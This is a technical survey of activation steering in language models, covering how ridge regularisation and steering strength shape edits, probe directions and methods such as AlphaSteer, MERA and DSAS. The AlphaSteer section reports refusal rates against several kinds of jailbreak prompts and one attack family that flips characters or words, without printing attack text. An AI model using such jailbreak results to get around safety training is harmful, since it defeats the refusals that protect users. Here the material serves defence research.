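The regularisation strength λ is used to calculate an edit and usually affects both its length and its direction. The steering strength α changes only the length of the finished edit. Changing one setting therefore often can't correct a mistake in the other, even though the symptoms look alike. A steered model can produce broken text because λ is too small or α is too large, and it can behave as if unedited because λ is too large or α is too small.

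### What α can and cannot repair

With a single probe, regularisation strength λ and steering strength α both only rescale the edit. The scaled ridge edit is αt w/(‖w‖² + λ), which points along w at every λ. If ‖w‖² is 4 and λ is 12, the edit has a quarter of its unregularised length, and setting α = 4 restores that length exactly.

With a readout map of several rows, the angle θ between the ridge edit and the correct edit δ* limits how close changing α can bring the two. Changing α moves the ridge edit along a straight line whose minimum distance from δ* is ‖δ*‖ sin θ. The table applies this to the earlier example with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01, where the correct edit is v₁ + v₂.

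| λ | Angle from correct edit | Distance from it at α = 1 | Best α | Distance at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82° | 10.00 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 4° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 18° | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 44° | 1.11 | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 44° | 1.41 | 102 | 0.99 |

At λ = 0, lowering α barely helps. The best α gives a distance of 1.40, compared with 1.41 for no edit. Lowering α shrinks the error and the useful part of the edit together, so a researcher who lowers it until the text is fluent again has also removed the useful part.

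Raising α compensates better when λ is large, but only partly. Between λ = 100 and λ = 10,000, the edit becomes 50 times shorter but turns by less than one degree. Once λ is far above every squared singular value, the edit is close to Aᵀt/λ before scaling by α, so only the ratio α/λ matters and a larger α can offset any further increase in λ. Raising α does not remove the 44-degree turn, however. At λ = 100, restoring the v₂ component in full would take α = 101, which would make the v₁ component 50 times too large.

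If the directions an edit needs have similar singular values, over-regularisation shortens the edit but barely changes its direction, so increasing α can correct it. For example, if v₁ and v₂ both had a singular value of 10, λ = 100 would halve both components and α = 2 would restore them.

### AlphaSteer and its rank-one matrix

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses both settings, and λ does not affect the direction of the edit. The method is designed to make a model refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), without refusing harmless ones.

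The method starts from a refusal vector r, the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average on harmful prompts that it answered. Adding r to every activation makes the model refuse harmless requests too. The researchers therefore fit a matrix Δ and apply

h′ = h + αΔh

so that Δh is close to r for a harmful prompt and close to zero for a benign one. (The paper uses the two letters the other way round, with α for the ridge weight and λ for the steering strength.)

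#### The projection and the fit

To protect benign prompts, Sheng and colleagues collect the last-token activations of about 14,000 of them as the columns of a matrix H_b. They then compute the singular directions of H_bH_bᵀ. A direction with a singular value of zero is one in which no benign activation has any component. With these directions as the columns of Û, the matrix

P = ÛÛᵀ

is a projection. It keeps the part of an activation that lies along the columns of Û and removes the rest, so PH_b = 0. Writing Δ as Δ̃P then guarantees that ΔH_b = 0, whatever Δ̃ is. The set of directions that P keeps is the null space of the benign activations.

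The researchers treat the smallest fraction p of the singular values as zero. With p = 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, P keeps about 2,458 of the 4,096 directions. The 1,638 it removes hold between 96% and 99% of the squared length of benign test activations, depending on the layer. P keeps the remaining 1% to 4%, so steering still slightly changes the activations on benign prompts.

For the harmful side, H_m holds the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts and R holds 2,000 identical copies of r. The researchers minimise

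‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + λ‖Δ̃P‖²

over Δ̃. (The published objective omits the squares, but the published solution is for the squared version.) Because P is symmetric and P² = P, the solution simplifies to

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀP (PH_mH_mᵀP + λP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation edits, reimplements the method and also builds R from identical copies of r.

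#### Why the matrix has rank one

Since every column of R is r, R equals r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of 2,000 ones. Substituting this into the solution gives

Δ = rwᵀ, with w = (PH_mH_mᵀP + λP)⁺PH_m1

and the edit becomes

αΔh = α(wᵀh)r

Because wᵀh is a single number, the matrix has rank one despite its 16.8 million entries. It always steers along r, with a strength proportional to wᵀh. λ appears only in w, which is the ridge solution to the much smaller problem of predicting the number 1 from Ph for every harmful prompt, with a penalty of λ‖w‖². AlphaSteer is therefore ordinary difference-in-means steering plus a linear gate that sets how much steering each input gets.

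The gate can take values below 0 or above 1. An unusual activation could therefore get a push longer than αr or, if its score is negative, a push away from refusal.

The gate can still fail in both familiar ways. Suppose only two directions remain after the projection. Two harmful training prompts have the coordinates (3, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), and a new benign prompt, which the projection doesn't fully remove, has the coordinates (0.1, −0.5).

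| Setting | Score, first harmful prompt | Score, second harmful prompt | Score, benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| λ = 1 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| λ = 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| λ = 1,000, α 72 times as large | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The scores in the last row include the extra factor of 72. Without a penalty, w fits both harmful prompts exactly by putting a weight of −2 on the second coordinate, where they barely differ. The benign prompt then gets a full push towards refusal, and lowering α weakens the push on all three prompts equally. At λ = 1,000 the edit is almost zero, but the scores are still in sensible proportion to each other. Raising α then gives almost exactly the same result as λ = 1.

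This kind of error is also possible in the real fit. In Llama, 2,000 harmful prompts give 2,000 equations for the roughly 2,458 free weights in w, so without a penalty an exact fit would normally exist.

#### Settings and results

Sheng and colleagues generally set λ to 10 and p to 0.6. They set α to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.14 for Gemma-2-9B-IT, and they steer a selection of middle layers. With 2,000 prompts, λ = 10 halves the contribution of a direction along which the harmful activations have a root-mean-square size of 0.07. How heavy a penalty this is depends on the layer. Sheng and colleagues varied α and p but report no tests of other λ values, so the results don't show whether 10 is a good choice or whether the choice matters.

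The tests applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The utility score averages four benchmarks: harmless questions that sound dangerous, general instructions and two sets of maths problems.

| Model | Attacks refused: unedited, fixed r, AlphaSteer | Utility: unedited, fixed r, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49%, 100%, 93% | 67.1, 29.1, 67.3 |
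| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21%, 100%, 97% | 77.6, 19.7, 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 25%, 99%, 98% | 63.8, 2.4, 62.4 |

The refusal figures are averages of the seven published attack scores. For Llama, these averages differ slightly from those printed in the paper. A fixed r and AlphaSteer steer activations in the same direction, so the large gap in utility must come from how strongly they steer on each prompt.

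Some of the responses counted as refusals may not be refusals. In one published example, Llama with the fixed vector answers an encoded jailbreak with an encoded reply that decodes to garbled text ("the Orderrinch to notice the strategory"). The fixed vector's defence success rate on that type of attack was 100%, so the judge seems to have counted some garbled text as a successful defence.

The results did depend on p. In Llama, raising p lets the fit use more directions:

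| p | Attacks refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 67.4 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 67.3 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 67.3 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 42.1 |

At p = 0.99 the projection removes only about 41 directions, so benign activations reach the gate almost intact and utility falls. This loss doesn't require division by a small singular value, so its cause differs from that of the damage described in the rule about regularisation. The two patterns look similar because in both, the effect is weak when the fit has few directions and harmful when it has too many.

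The benign data matter for the same reason. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, utility fell to 52.9. Leaving out the mathematics prompts did little harm, because the remaining prompts covered 92% of the squared length of the mathematics activations. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network left the refusal rate about the same but cut utility to 56.1, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting.

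### Setting the strength for each input

Even with a perfect direction, a single steering strength α will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. AlphaSteer's score adjusts the strength as a by-product of fitting a matrix. Other methods keep a given steering vector and calculate the strength directly.

#### A threshold on predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduce a method called MERA for reducing a model's mistakes. They train a linear probe to predict the model's error, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. If the predicted error wᵀh is above a threshold τ, the edit is the shortest one that brings it down to τ:

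δ = (τ − wᵀh) w/‖w‖²

If the predicted error is already at or below τ, the edit is zero. This is the single-probe formula with a target that depends on the input. A second version of the formula in the paper has a misplaced sign, so implementing it would leave the high-error inputs unchanged and raise the predicted error of the others. The researchers choose τ on held-out data and don't steer if no threshold gives a statistically reliable gain.

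The researchers measure the effect of steering as the net share of wrong answers it corrects. If accuracy falls, the score is minus the share of right answers that steering makes wrong. Across five classification tasks and six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, MERA improved results for 14 of the 30 combinations of task and model when the researchers read the answer at the last prompt token. It left 15 unchanged and made one worse by 0.01. The gains reached 0.87 on spam detection, but on two sets of exam questions MERA mostly applied no steering.

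Adding the probe's weights without such scaling had almost no effect on the yes/no task (between −0.04 and 0.01, compared with 0.15 to 0.53 for MERA). Evidently the probe's direction was useful but the unscaled edit was too short, a kind of failure that a larger α fixes. Hedström and colleagues did not measure fluency.

#### The edge of the natural distribution

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the steering strength α, for each token and layer, to the largest value that keeps the edited activation h + αv within the range of activations collected from prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour. The steering vector v is the mean of those activations minus the mean from prompts on which the model doesn't show that behaviour.

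They measure that range with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where activations vary less. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations fall. Setting the squared distance of h + αv equal to ε² gives a quadratic equation in α, and the method takes the larger root. If no α brings h + αv within the range, the equation has no real root, and the method takes the α that brings it closest.

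Suppose that, in one dimension, v = 4 and activations with the behaviour have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 95% of them lie between 5.1 and 12.9. The method steers every activation to the upper end of this range, well above the mean. An activation of 5 gets α = 1.98, and an activation of 12 gets α = 0.23. An activation of 14 is above the range, so it gets α = −0.27, which pulls it back.

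This rule for α has its own regularisation setting. The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, and a full inverse would magnify noise along directions with little variance. Vogels's group therefore first truncates the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variance. In tests on one small Gemma model, the steering effect was highest and most stable when they kept between 30% and 42% of the variance. The truncation changes the calculated α but not v.

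The group compared the method with fixed strengths and with a version of MERA on open-ended text from six models, in tasks about hallucination, refusal and preference for immediate reward. They used Hedström's effect measure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table averages the published results over all models and tasks.

| Method | Effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
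| Fixed α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA version | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The adaptive rule had a much larger effect than either fixed strength and raised perplexity slightly. The result for MERA is less informative because Vogels's group tested a method quite different from the original. They replaced the error probe with a difference in means and calibrated the threshold on spam messages.

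They attribute MERA's collapses to large strengths. On the refusal task with Gemma-2-2B, MERA had an average strength (α) of 0.28 and a perplexity of 18.1, while their own method had an average α of 0.12 and a perplexity of 7.9. But on the reward task, their method had an average α of 0.33 and a perplexity of only 4.0. The two tasks use different vectors, so equal strengths needn't mean equal displacements, but average α alone is clearly not enough to predict whether the text will collapse.

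#### A gate for any method

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision about when to steer from the choice of edit. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish inputs with unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text, from neutral ones. Its output g, between 0 and 1, then mixes the original activation with the steered one:

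h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

T can be any steering method. If T adds αv, the result is h + gαv, so each token gets its own strength, which is at most α. AlphaSteer's score has no such upper limit.

One weakness is that the researchers train the gate on each text's average activation but apply it to single tokens, because they have no labels for which tokens are toxic. They reduce the number of dimensions before the regression, since a regression can easily use noise alone to separate a few examples in thousands of dimensions. They report that adding DSAS to existing methods improves the trade-off between toxicity and general performance, and that DSAS reduces toxicity more than MERA and AlphaSteer while preserving more of the model's performance.

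Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues criticise AlphaSteer because its number of learnable parameters grows with the square of the activation's size, which they say makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. The rank-one property weakens this argument, because the regression effectively fits one vector, w, with at most as many free parameters as the activation has entries. This is about the size of a DSAS gate before dimensionality reduction. Overfitting is still a risk because w can have more free parameters than there are harmful prompts, not because the matrix is large.

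### What sweeps of α show about λ

Sweeps of α support a two-sided failure in steering strength. They are only indirect evidence about λ.

Sheng's group tested AlphaSteer on Llama against a family of jailbreaks that flip characters or words. For one variant, the model refused none of the attacks at any α up to 0.3. It refused 2% at 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. Against a different attack, α = 0.1 raised refusals from 61% to 99%, so a strength that works against one attack can be too weak against another.

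In Vogels's experiments with fixed strengths, α = 1 was too weak for the reward task with Llama-3.1-8B, where raising it to 1.5 increased the effect from 0.17 to 0.40 and left perplexity at 3.7. On the refusal task with Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase cut the effect from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised perplexity from 5.8 to 7.6, so α = 1.5 was too strong.

None of these experiments changes λ, and a sweep of α can't replace a sweep of λ. Raising α lengthens an edit along a direction that the researcher chose because it represents the concept, while lowering λ lengthens an edit mainly along weak directions. Long edits of both kinds can damage text, but the damage may begin at very different lengths.

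A large enough α makes any nonzero edit much larger than the activation, whereas lowering λ to zero only takes the edit as far as the pseudoinverse solution. Setting α to zero removes every edit, but some edits remain even when λ is very large.

A good α also depends on λ. Sheng's group used an α of 0.14 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, with λ generally at 10. The difference in α could come from the length of r, each model's sensitivity to r, or how much the same λ shrinks the scores in each model. To isolate the effect of λ on direction, a researcher would have to rescale the edits made with each λ to the same length before comparing the text they produce.

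## Probes: settings that predict well and settings that steer well

An edit built from an existing probe points along the probe's weights w, so a penalty on the edit can change only its length. But researchers usually also regularise the earlier fit that produces w, and the λ in that fit changes the edit's direction. The λ that makes a probe most accurate is often a poor choice for steering.

### The path of a ridge probe

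Suppose a researcher has activations hᵢ with labels yᵢ, which are 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is not. A ridge probe minimises

average of (wᵀhᵢ + c − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

over w and c. Write Δμ for the difference in means, π for the share of examples with label 1, and Σ for the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around the mean of their own class. Setting the derivatives to zero and eliminating c gives

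(Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ + λI) w = π(1 − π)Δμ

The term ΔμΔμᵀw is just Δμ multiplied by the number Δμᵀw. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves

(Σ + λI) w = π(1 − π)(1 − Δμᵀw) Δμ

The number in front of Δμ is always positive, so w points along

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

At λ = 0, this is the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. As λ grows, λI outweighs Σ and the expression approaches Δμ/λ, so its length shrinks to zero while its direction approaches that of the difference in means. If the researcher rescales the vector to length 1 before steering, very heavy regularisation still gives a full-strength edit.

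Suppose two coordinates have within-class variances of 1 and 0.01 (standard deviations of 1 and 0.1), and Δμ = (1, 0.1). The class means then differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate. The table shows how a step of length 1 changes with λ. The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, assuming both classes are normally distributed.

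| λ | Direction | Angle from Δμ | Step in coordinate 1 (standard deviations) | Step in coordinate 2 (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 79° | 0.1 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 39° | 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | (1, 0.11) | 0.6° | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.76 |

The probe at λ = 0 predicts best, but a unit step along it moves the second coordinate ten times as far as the classes differ and hardly moves the first. At λ = 10, the step almost exactly equals the difference between the classes.

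When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and the path no longer starts at the Fisher discriminant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that as λ approaches zero, w approaches the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every direction in which the training examples vary within their classes. Every training example in a class then gets the same score. The probe looks perfect on its training data because there are too few examples to show how activations vary along the directions it uses.

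### Three ways to set the length

Whether a large λ removes the edit depends on how the researcher then uses w. The next table gives the length of the edit under three rules, for the same two-coordinate example with equal numbers in each class.

| λ | Add w as it is | Rescale w to length 1 | Raise the score by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 22.4 |

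An edit that adds the raw weights vanishes as λ grows, as edits usually do. If the edit must instead raise the score by a fixed amount t, it gets longer as λ grows, because the shortest such edit has length t/‖w‖ and a larger λ shrinks w. At λ = 10, this edit is 22 times as long as the difference between the classes, so too much regularisation might well make a model produce broken text.

Setting t to the difference between the classes' average scores, wᵀΔμ, prevents this. The edit's length is then ‖Δμ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and Δμ, so it cannot exceed ‖Δμ‖.

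### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had a similar problem interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a decoder's weights, which extract a variable from the data, from its pattern, which describes how the variable appears in the data.

In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second weight is as large as the first, even though the second sensor records no brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in the brain signal changes only the first sensor. Adding (1, −1) to the readings to imitate the brain signal would also change the second sensor's reading.

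In another example, the class averages differ only in the first of two correlated channels, but the Fisher discriminant gives the second channel twice as much weight, with a direction of (1, 2). With the same covariances, λ = 1 would change the weights to (1, 0.26), much closer to the pattern (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues convert a single decoder's weights into a pattern by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of all the data. For the Fisher discriminant, this pattern is proportional to Δμ, the difference in means.

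They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distracting component 60%. An unregularised classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A squared penalty, with its strength chosen by cross-validation, raised the correlation only to 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance between each channel and the label, which for two classes is proportional to the difference in means.

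Results from image networks are similar. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artefacts such as timestamps into medical images to compare each estimated direction with the change in activations that the artefact caused. Classifier weights separated images with and without the artefact better than patterns did, but patterns aligned better with the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers, on all three datasets. They also found that the weights depended on the regularisation strength and, when data were scarce, on the random seed.

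A pattern still describes a correlation. If positive reviews in a dataset are also longer, the difference in means includes length as well as sentiment, and no choice of λ can separate the two.

### Measuring the edit by natural variation

The ordinary penalty ‖δ‖² charges the same price for a step of a given length in every direction. An alternative is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

which charges the same price for a step of one standard deviation in every direction. The cheapest edit that changes the score by t is then

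δ = t Σw / (wᵀΣw)

This is Shu's formula for estimating earlier activations when the readout map has one row and no noise. For the Fisher probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, so Σw = Δμ. If t is the difference between the classes' average scores, the edit equals Δμ.

In the two-coordinate example, the scores differ by 2 when w = (1, 10). The shortest edit that produces this change is (0.02, 0.20), and the covariance-weighted edit (1, 0.1) produces it too. The shortest edit is a fifth as long as the covariance-weighted one, but it is longer when measured in standard deviations (1.98 compared with 1.41). It barely changes the first coordinate, even though that coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared distance between the class means.

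The two penalties also require opposite choices of λ when training the probe. Raising λ turns the edit towards Δμ under the ordinary penalty, but away from it under the covariance-weighted penalty. In the second case, the edit is Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which equals Δμ at λ = 0 and shrinks most in the low-variance components as λ rises. At λ = 10, the direction of this edit is (1, 0.001).

When there are too few examples for Σ to be invertible, the formula fails near λ = 0 because Σw approaches zero. Multiplying w by the covariance of all the activations, as Haufe's group does, still gives a multiple of Δμ there. But for a two-class probe, a researcher can get this direction by subtracting the class means, which requires no λ.

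### Probe weights compared with differences in means

Earlier studies of language models compared the two ends of the regularisation path, the difference in means and the trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker report that work from 2023 and 2024 found that the difference in means can steer better, and that the 2025 benchmark AxBench found that the two can detect a concept equally well but have different effects as edits.

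Sadeghi and Becker tested the directions in between. They calculated (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ for 13 values of λ, rescaled each vector to length 1, and used it both as a probe and as an edit. They did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it for two concepts, truthfulness, from a set of questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews.

To make the comparison fair, they chose a separate α for each direction so that every edit disturbed unrelated text equally. They measured the disturbance by how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities after 200 neutral sentences. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one, or in the odds of positive words relative to negative ones.

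In the table, τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The ranges contain the settings within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of the difference in means. In the matched tests, the probe's input text had the same format as the steering prompts.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
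|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best λ was larger for steering than for probing in every row and in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, but it was usually the better edit.

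It is less certain whether some intermediate λ beats the difference in means. For sentiment, a λ chosen on one set of reviews gave a 27–56% larger effect than the difference in means on another set. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the matched test reversed the usual result. The direction at λ = τ beat the difference in means, mainly because the difference in means had become much weaker without the instruction in the original prompt.

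#### Why the best probes steered weakly

In the experiment, researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard with probes from the low-λ end of the path as with the difference in means before reaching the same disturbance. This gives little support to the concern, raised by the two-coordinate example, that an under-regularised probe is a dangerous edit because it moves activations many standard deviations along directions in which they hardly vary. The result agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that steps towards high-variance directions did more damage than random ones, though both results depend on particular measures of harm.

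The directions at low λ steered weakly because they were poorly aligned with Δμ, with cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46. If only the part of an edit along Δμ affects behaviour, an edit's relative effect is this cosine multiplied by how much larger the researcher can make the edit. For truthfulness in Llama, this calculation predicts a relative effect of 0.38 at λ = τ, 0.74 at 10τ and 0.96 at 100τ. The measured values were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00.

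The calculation reproduced the shape of the curve in all six cases but underestimated the effect on sentiment. In Qwen at 100τ, it predicted 1.19, but the measured value was 1.51, so some of the edit outside Δμ was also useful. In these tests, too small a λ mostly weakened the effect. The disturbances were tiny, at about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, but the researchers did not measure the fluency of generated text, so the results don't rule out broken text at higher strengths.

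#### When a shared direction fails

A concept can be easy to predict across many inputs even if no single direction steers all of them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) took activations from models that were reasoning step by step, copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer became correct. A linear probe for each task predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

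For steering, they used class means instead of the probe's weights, partly because the weights also cancel noise. For each question, they took the mean of the successful activations, subtracted half the mean of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the activation from the immediate-answer run to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy across 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

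The experiment did not steer with probe weights, so it doesn't directly compare them with means. Finding the directions for individual questions also required knowing the correct answers, which the researchers used to label the activations. But the gap between 85% and 46% shows that averaging over different inputs can produce a bad shared direction, and no choice of λ would fix that.

### How recent studies choose λ

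Most methods for choosing a probe's λ favour the value that predicts best. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, that value would be near τ, where the effect on truthfulness was only 21–64% of what the difference in means achieved with the original texts. The relation maps of Hernandez's group had a similar mismatch, with predictions holding steady at ranks where the edits were getting worse.

Other studies fix λ in advance. In *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained a ridge classifier on an image model's activations to detect AI-generated pictures. They used λ = 0.15 in all their main experiments. Their formula adds λ to a sum over examples, so with 1,000 examples, 0.15 would correspond to 0.00015 in (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. They described the classifier's weights as a steering vector but used them only for detection.

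A fixed λ also appears in a method designed for steering. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, define a ridge mean-difference estimator,

v = (Σ_N + λI)⁻¹Δμ

and rescale v to length 1. Here Δμ is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers, and Σ_N is the covariance of the answered prompts alone. The main experiments use λ = 0.01 throughout, so they do not show how the choice affects steering.

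At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A λ of 0.01 would therefore be close to the best probing setting in Llama, but only about two millionths of τ in Gemma.

Choosing λ for prediction may also have weakened an edit in another part of their study. They fitted ridge maps from one model's activations to another's, choosing λ by how well the maps predicted activations on unseen neutral text. They then used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. The transferred steering vectors, which were differences in means, kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This comparison is only approximate because the two percentages measure different things. The maps also fitted text about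 the concepts less well than neutral text, which could explain part of the loss.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the labels itself, even if the model does not represent the concept. With 500 linearly independent activations in 4,096 dimensions, a probe with λ = 0 can fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on new examples catches most of this, but not if the same words appear in the training and test sets, because the probe can memorise which label goes with which word.

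Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect such memorisation. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. If it scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model represents, whereas a control score of 60% would make the evidence stronger. Raising λ can widen the gap between the two scores by making arbitrary labels harder to fit, as long as the probe can still learn the real task.

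Mehrafarin and Konstas include control tasks for their probes. They also keep all activations from the same question in the same data split, because a probe could otherwise match a test example to a chain of reasoning from its training data.

A control task tests a probe as a detector, but testing it as an edit requires a different control, such as a random direction that disturbs neutral text as much as the probe's direction does. Sadeghi and Becker used such a control when they steered models towards saying that they did not know an answer. The table shows how many more answers, in percentage points, became "I don't know" on questions where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers.

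| Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Best probe | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The probe was clearly worse than the difference in means only in Llama. It did far better than the random direction in all three models, so a probe chosen for prediction can still be useful for editing activations.

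## How to find a working range

Researchers on inverse problems use four standard rules for choosing λ. All four take little compute because they need only the equations or the training data, but this also means they don't measure how an edited model's text turns out.

### The standard rules

Morozov's discrepancy principle starts from the size of the error in t. If the error has length e, the rule takes the largest λ for which

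‖Aδ − t‖ ≤ ke

where k is a safety factor slightly above 1. The motivation, according to *Regula falsi based automatic regularization method for PDE constrained optimization* (2018), is that fitting the data more closely than the error allows need not improve the solution and can lead to overfitting. The rule assumes that the researcher knows e.

The L-curve method doesn't require e. It plots the length of the solution against the residual, ‖Aδ − t‖, on logarithmic axes, with one point for each λ. The curve is often L-shaped. Magnified noise dominates the solution on the steep part, and the penalty causes most of the error on the flat part. The method selects the λ at the corner, the point of greatest curvature. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) warns that some problems produce no L shape, in which case the method can't select a λ.

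Generalised cross-validation picks the λ whose solution would best predict a measurement left out of the fit, such as a missing pixel in *The Image Deblurring Problem*. It estimates this without refitting, from the score

‖Aδ − t‖² / (m − Σfᵢ)²

where m is the number of equations and the fᵢ are the filter factors. The lowest score wins. The rule assumes that the errors in the equations are independent and about equally large.

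The table applies these rules to the earlier example with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01, where the third component of t is an error of 0.1.

| λ | Residual | Edit length | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.050 | 5.20 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 1.68 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 1.41 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.0154 |
| 1 | 0.519 | 1.11 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 5.10 | 0.50 | 4.19 |

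As λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the edit becomes 73% shorter and the residual doubles. From 0.01 to 1, the edit becomes only 21% shorter, while the residual grows fivefold. The corner is therefore close to 0.01, which is a good choice here.

With e = 0.1 and k = 1, the discrepancy principle gives almost the same value, 0.013. But if the researcher estimates the error at 0.05, it gives about 0.0001, and the edit is nearly four times too long. If the researcher estimates the error at 0.2, it gives 0.21, and the edit loses 17% of its v₂ component. In this example, underestimating the error is much worse than overestimating it.

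The cross-validation score is also lowest near 0.01, but it differs by only 1% between 0.01 and 0.0001. With three equations, cross-validation can hardly distinguish a good edit from one that is mostly noise.

Rules that don't use the noise level also have a theoretical limit. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) refers to the Bakushinskii veto, a theorem that no such rule can guarantee convergence to the right solution of an ill-posed problem in the worst case as the noise shrinks to zero. The rules can still work well at ordinary noise levels.

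For fitted maps and probes, researchers usually set some examples aside, fit the map at several values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-out examples. This assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs on which the researcher will use the map. As a shortcut, Timmermans and Alvarez propose estimating the noise from a preliminary fit and calculating λ from that estimate. When there are more unknowns than examples, an unregularised fit leaves no residual from which to estimate the noise, so they fit the model on each half of the data and test it on the other half.

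### Why a good fit is not enough

In an edit, t specifies a desired change, whereas in an ordinary inverse problem it is a noisy measurement of something that exists. A small residual means only that the readout map predicts the desired change. The network may not make that change, and even if it does, the text may not show the intended behaviour.

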